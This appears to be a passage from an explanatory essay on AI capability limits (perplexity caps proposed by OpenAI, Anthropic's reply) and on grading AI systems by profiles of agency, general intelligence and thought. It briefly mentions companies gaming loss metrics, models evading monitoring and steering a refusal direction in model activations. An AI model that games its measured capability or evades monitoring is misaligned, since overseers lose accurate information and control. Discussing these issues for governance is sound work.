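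OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and that the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a cutoff chosen openly for a purpose. They did not give a number, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty for violations.

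A numerical cutoff might start to matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

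A kink can be a sign of a continuous phase transition, but this one appears on a graph of loss against time, so it may only show that OpenAI started working faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls a version of this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat". In that version, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its first stage of training, then benefited from two years of research at once. The public statements gw cites about OpenAI's work make this plausible, but calling it the null hypothesis does not make it more plausible.

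Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), summarises the drawbacks.

The main drawback is that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on an overall measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of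 o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, so no perplexity limit would stop it. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell apart from ordinary design choices.

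Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The measure of research speed is the closest to *r*, so it might give some warning of a real threshold.

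Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would gain time and companies could improve it later. Their main concern is that developers would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't use under the limit. Suppose a limit held for six months while research continued at the 2026 pace. Log-perplexity could then fall by about 0.078 soon after the limit ended, as much as it fell in three and a half years at the earlier rate. The public would see a jump even though research had progressed smoothly, unless companies lifted the limit in small steps.

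## Grading AI systems by profile instead of sorting them into kinds

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's remark raises the yes-or-no question of whether Astra is generally intelligent. People also ask whether AI systems are agents, and whether they think.

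A supporter of the continuity claim would ask instead how much of each ability a system has and how to measure it. The answer would be a profile that grades the system on several dimensions. Levin's proposal is simpler because it uses a single scale.

### What it takes to change a system

Levin ranks systems on an "axis of persuadability" according to which kind of intervention changes their behaviour most efficiently. The further right a system is on the axis, the less someone needs to know about how it works to change its behaviour.

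| System | Most efficient way to change it | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuild the parts | How the mechanism works |
| Thermostat | Reset the goal | How to set the temperature, but not how the heating reaches it |
| Dog | Reward and punish | What the dog likes, but not how its brain stores the lesson |
| Human adult | Give a reason | What the person would find convincing |

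A scientist can place a system too far right by attributing hopes to a thermostat, or too far left by trying to train a dog one neuron at a time.

The thermostat and the dog are fairly easy to place. A language-model agent, which uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in steps, is much harder to place because all four methods work on it. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes research on 13 models in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused requests. Engineers could push the activity either way along that direction, which is a form of rewiring. The agent's operator can also reset its goal by editing a line of instructions, its developers can reward it during training, and a user can give it a reason to do something else.

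The most efficient method depends on who is using it and how long the change has to last. Praise has no lasting effect on a model whose parameters no longer change. A good argument may work for one conversation but have no effect in the next, unless the agent has a memory.

It is also unclear whether arguments persuade the agent or merely trigger a response. Levin reserves the right end of the axis for systems that can understand an argument. An experimenter could test this by asking the agent to change its plan and giving it a sound reason, an unsound reason of the same length, or no reason. An agent that changed its plan equally often in all three cases would not be responding to the argument. People would not get a perfect score either, so the result would be a matter of degree.

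The experiments might therefore put one agent at several points on the axis, which is meant to give each system a single position.

### Is it an agent?

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction, measured on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with effects on the physical world counting for more than effects in a simulation. The other two are the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the range of tasks it can do. The paper profiles four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

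| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it is more of an agent than either, whatever weight each dimension gets. The same is true of the Waymo car compared with AlphaGo. Ranking the other three pairs requires deciding which dimensions matter more. Adding up the levels would put the car one point ahead of Claude, but that treats a step in generality as equal to a step in autonomy.

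A system's profile is more useful than its total score for deciding how to oversee it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest closer monitoring for more autonomous systems and stricter safety measures for those that act on the physical world. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian but is unlikely to cause problems in accounting or medicine, whereas a general-purpose agent could cause problems in many fields at once.

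Grading still involves drawing lines. Six levels on each of four dimensions require 20 boundaries, and someone has to choose them, just as legislators choose the cutoffs in AI law. A graded profile can also change abruptly, so describing systems by degree doesn't imply that the degrees change smoothly. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades affects the market through the people who follow its advice. If its owner lets it place orders itself, its efficacy rises at once, though the model is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare the effects of adding tools, reasoning or memory to "phase shifts".

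Solé and colleagues define agency differently, as how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. They express this as the sensitivity of its expected survival to its way of choosing actions. A bacterium has some agency because it will starve if it keeps swimming away from food. An AI program has very little, since engineers can copy, pause or restart it whatever it does. On this definition a bacterium is more of an agent than Claude, though Claude would probably rank higher on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels.

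More measurements wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two schemes measure different things. Even under the survival definition, an AI system's circumstances matter as much as its program. If an AI agent had to earn the money for its servers, and its owner deleted it when the money ran out, its choices would start to affect its survival.

### Do the empty regions mark real kinds?

Solé and colleagues use agency as one axis of a map, or "cognition space". They draw three maps, one for living things and engineered tissues that mostly lack neurons, one for animals and artificial systems, and one for pairs of humans and AI systems. The second map's other axes are computational complexity and how much individuals interact. On this map, artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, and a large gap separates them from animals.

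All three maps have such gaps. Although Levin co-wrote it, the paper says that attempts to map cognition meet "gaps, discontinuities, and voids" and find clusters instead of smooth continua. A critic of the continuity claim could argue that the clusters are real kinds, and that a smooth scale hides the boundaries between them.

Whether this is right depends on why a region is empty. Some gaps can be filled, as inventors filled the one between bicycles and motorcycles with mopeds and electric bicycles, but nothing can fill the gap between carbon, which has six protons, and nitrogen, which has seven. The best way to find out whether a gap can be filled is to try to build something in it. On the human-AI map, the region of long, flexible conversation was almost empty until language models filled it.

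The agency gap may be harder to fill. Organisms constantly replace their own parts while remaining the same individual, and Solé and colleagues think engineers are far from matching this. They hope that hybrids of living and artificial parts will fill part of the gap. If every attempt at an intermediate either broke down or behaved like one of the existing clusters, that would be good evidence that the clusters are real kinds.

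The maps can't show how wide the gaps are. The researchers placed systems relative to one another and say that the spaces are "non-metric", so distance on the page doesn't measure anything. The axes of the human-AI map also differ between the text and the caption. In the text, they are the AI's complexity, the human's control over the interaction and the depth of their exchange. Human cognitive complexity replaces human control in the caption, and a gap that appears with one set of axes might not appear with the other.

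### Is it generally intelligent?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

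| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. They add that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't replace weeks of experience.

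A full score is a demanding standard. An adult who has forgotten calculus would lose points in mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The 100-point line is therefore another cutoff, and most of the information is in the scores below it.

A system's score also depends on which abilities are measured. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind alone. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight in its measure of generality to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect scores in reasoning and language but no body would get only 50 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions and finds that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition and on which humans the system has to match.

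The same ten scores give different results depending on how one combines them. An ordinary average lets good mathematics make up for bad memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system is only as general as its weakest abilities allow. Fourati averages the results of a range of rules that penalize weaknesses increasingly heavily, which gives GPT-5 only 24 percent and GPT-4 7 percent.

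One of these rules is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and gets 16 percent for GPT-5, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that result.

The choice of rule also determines whether progress looks sudden. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 1 percent of the maximum and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, while the true geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39 percent. Someone who followed only the geometric mean might conclude that general intelligence had arrived suddenly.

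### Near-perfect mathematics, unreliable freelance work

GPT-6 Astra is even more uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*), and later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). But it scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of a rival model.

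The average of the two scores is 59 percent. A company that saw only this number might expect Astra to be fairly good at both kinds of work, but it is excellent at one and unreliable at the other. The label "AGI" hides the same difference. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the freelance projects are much better evidence of the ability to do such work than the mathematics is.

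However, the two percentages aren't on a common scale. If two freelancers were equally good, each would presumably beat the other about half the time, so a score of 50 percent on the Remote Labor Index might mean equality with professionals. The contrast is most informative when compared with people's abilities, since hardly any freelancer could solve the mathematics problems but many can finish an ordinary project.

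A low score on projects also doesn't show that Astra lacks some special ability that humans have. If a project has 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time without correcting its mistakes, the agent will complete about 21 percent of such projects. Or the agent might do most steps perfectly and always fail at one, such as checking how a video looks. Developers would need to know where the projects went wrong to tell these explanations apart. They could fix the first problem by gradually improving reliability, but the second might require a new component.

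Different overall scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. For software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a different combined index, which put Astra five points behind Fable overall.

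A profile can have such problems too, because each score in it depends on how the testers ran the test. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra's result on a set of abstract puzzles varied by 37 percentage points depending on the software that connected it to the test. Testing a system on the work it will do avoids some of this uncertainty. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

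### Does it think, or only imitate thinking?

Some critics object that all these scores measure performance, and that an AI system could perform perfectly without any intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls AI "agency without intelligence". Gilestro, a neurobiologist, reconstructs Floridi's argument as follows:

1. Intelligence requires working with meanings.
2. Language models work only with the form of a text, not its meaning.
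3. Therefore, language models are not intelligent, however well they perform.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gilestro objects that nothing a model does could count against the second premise, because a critic can attribute any answer, however good, to clever handling of form. He calls this way of protecting a conclusion the mimicry trap.

If mimicry just means copying, researchers can test for it. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead, so they had learned more than the movements they saw. Researchers also trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board, and its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics,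 and a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written.

These results refute the claim that language models only repeat their training text, but not the claim that words mean something only to a being that has seen and touched the things they refer to. Gilestro takes the second claim seriously, along with the objection that models have no goals of their own. He asks only that critics say in advance what evidence would change their minds and apply the same standard to people and animals. A critic who did so would in effect add another dimension to the profile, such as how well a system connects words with what its cameras and hands detect.

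Gilestro's conclusion also depends partly on his definition. He defines intelligence as the flexible pursuit of goals in many environments, so behaviour counts as evidence from the start. Levin's broad definition of cognition has a similar problem, as the triviality objection to basal cognition showed. A philosopher who thinks intelligence requires meaning is using a different concept, and evidence about flexible behaviour can't show that this concept is wrong.

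In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer the narrower objection that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". They write that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for leaving descendants. The objection is a bad argument because a simple goal can produce a complicated system. This doesn't show that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does.

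People can make many practical decisions without settling the dispute. An agent that only imitates planning can still spend its owner's money, so the owner needs to know how well the agent performs and how much it can do without permission.

### Who has to prove what

The two sides, and those between them, assign the burden of proof differently.

| Position | Who has to argue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
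| Levin | Anyone who separates systems that know from those that only "know" | Evolution and engineered hybrids make a sharp line implausible |
| Floridi, as Gilestro reads him | Anyone who credits a model with intelligence, using more than its performance | Handling form is not the same as handling meaning |
| Cautious sceptics | Anyone who credits a machine with thought | People see minds even in very simple programs |
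| Gilestro | Anyone who denies that language models have any intelligence | Recent evidence has removed the reason for presuming that they have none |
| Hussain and colleagues | Both sides, who should name the ability and the test | People can overrate machines, but also their own uniqueness |

Levin and the cautious sceptics disagree less than the table suggests. Someone can believe that thought comes in degrees and still want strong evidence before placing a chatbot high on the scale. Levin defends using the same words for every kind of mind by noting that Newton didn't invent a second word for gravity when he applied it to the Moon. But Newton could justify this because the same law predicted the motion of both the Moon and a falling object. Levin's case is strongest where one method, such as training by reward, works on very different systems.

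Gilestro's claim that the default has shifted risks replacing one pseudo-null with another. He makes a stronger case for treating a system's behaviour and what researchers find inside it as evidence that changes a probability. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that a model can plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of systems able to plan would pass, but only 10 percent of the others. Passing is 9 times as likely for a system that can plan, so the sceptic should move to even odds. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, and 80 percent of systems unable to plan could pass as well, passing would be only 1.125 times as likely for a system that can plan, and the sceptic's estimate should rise from 10 percent to about 11.
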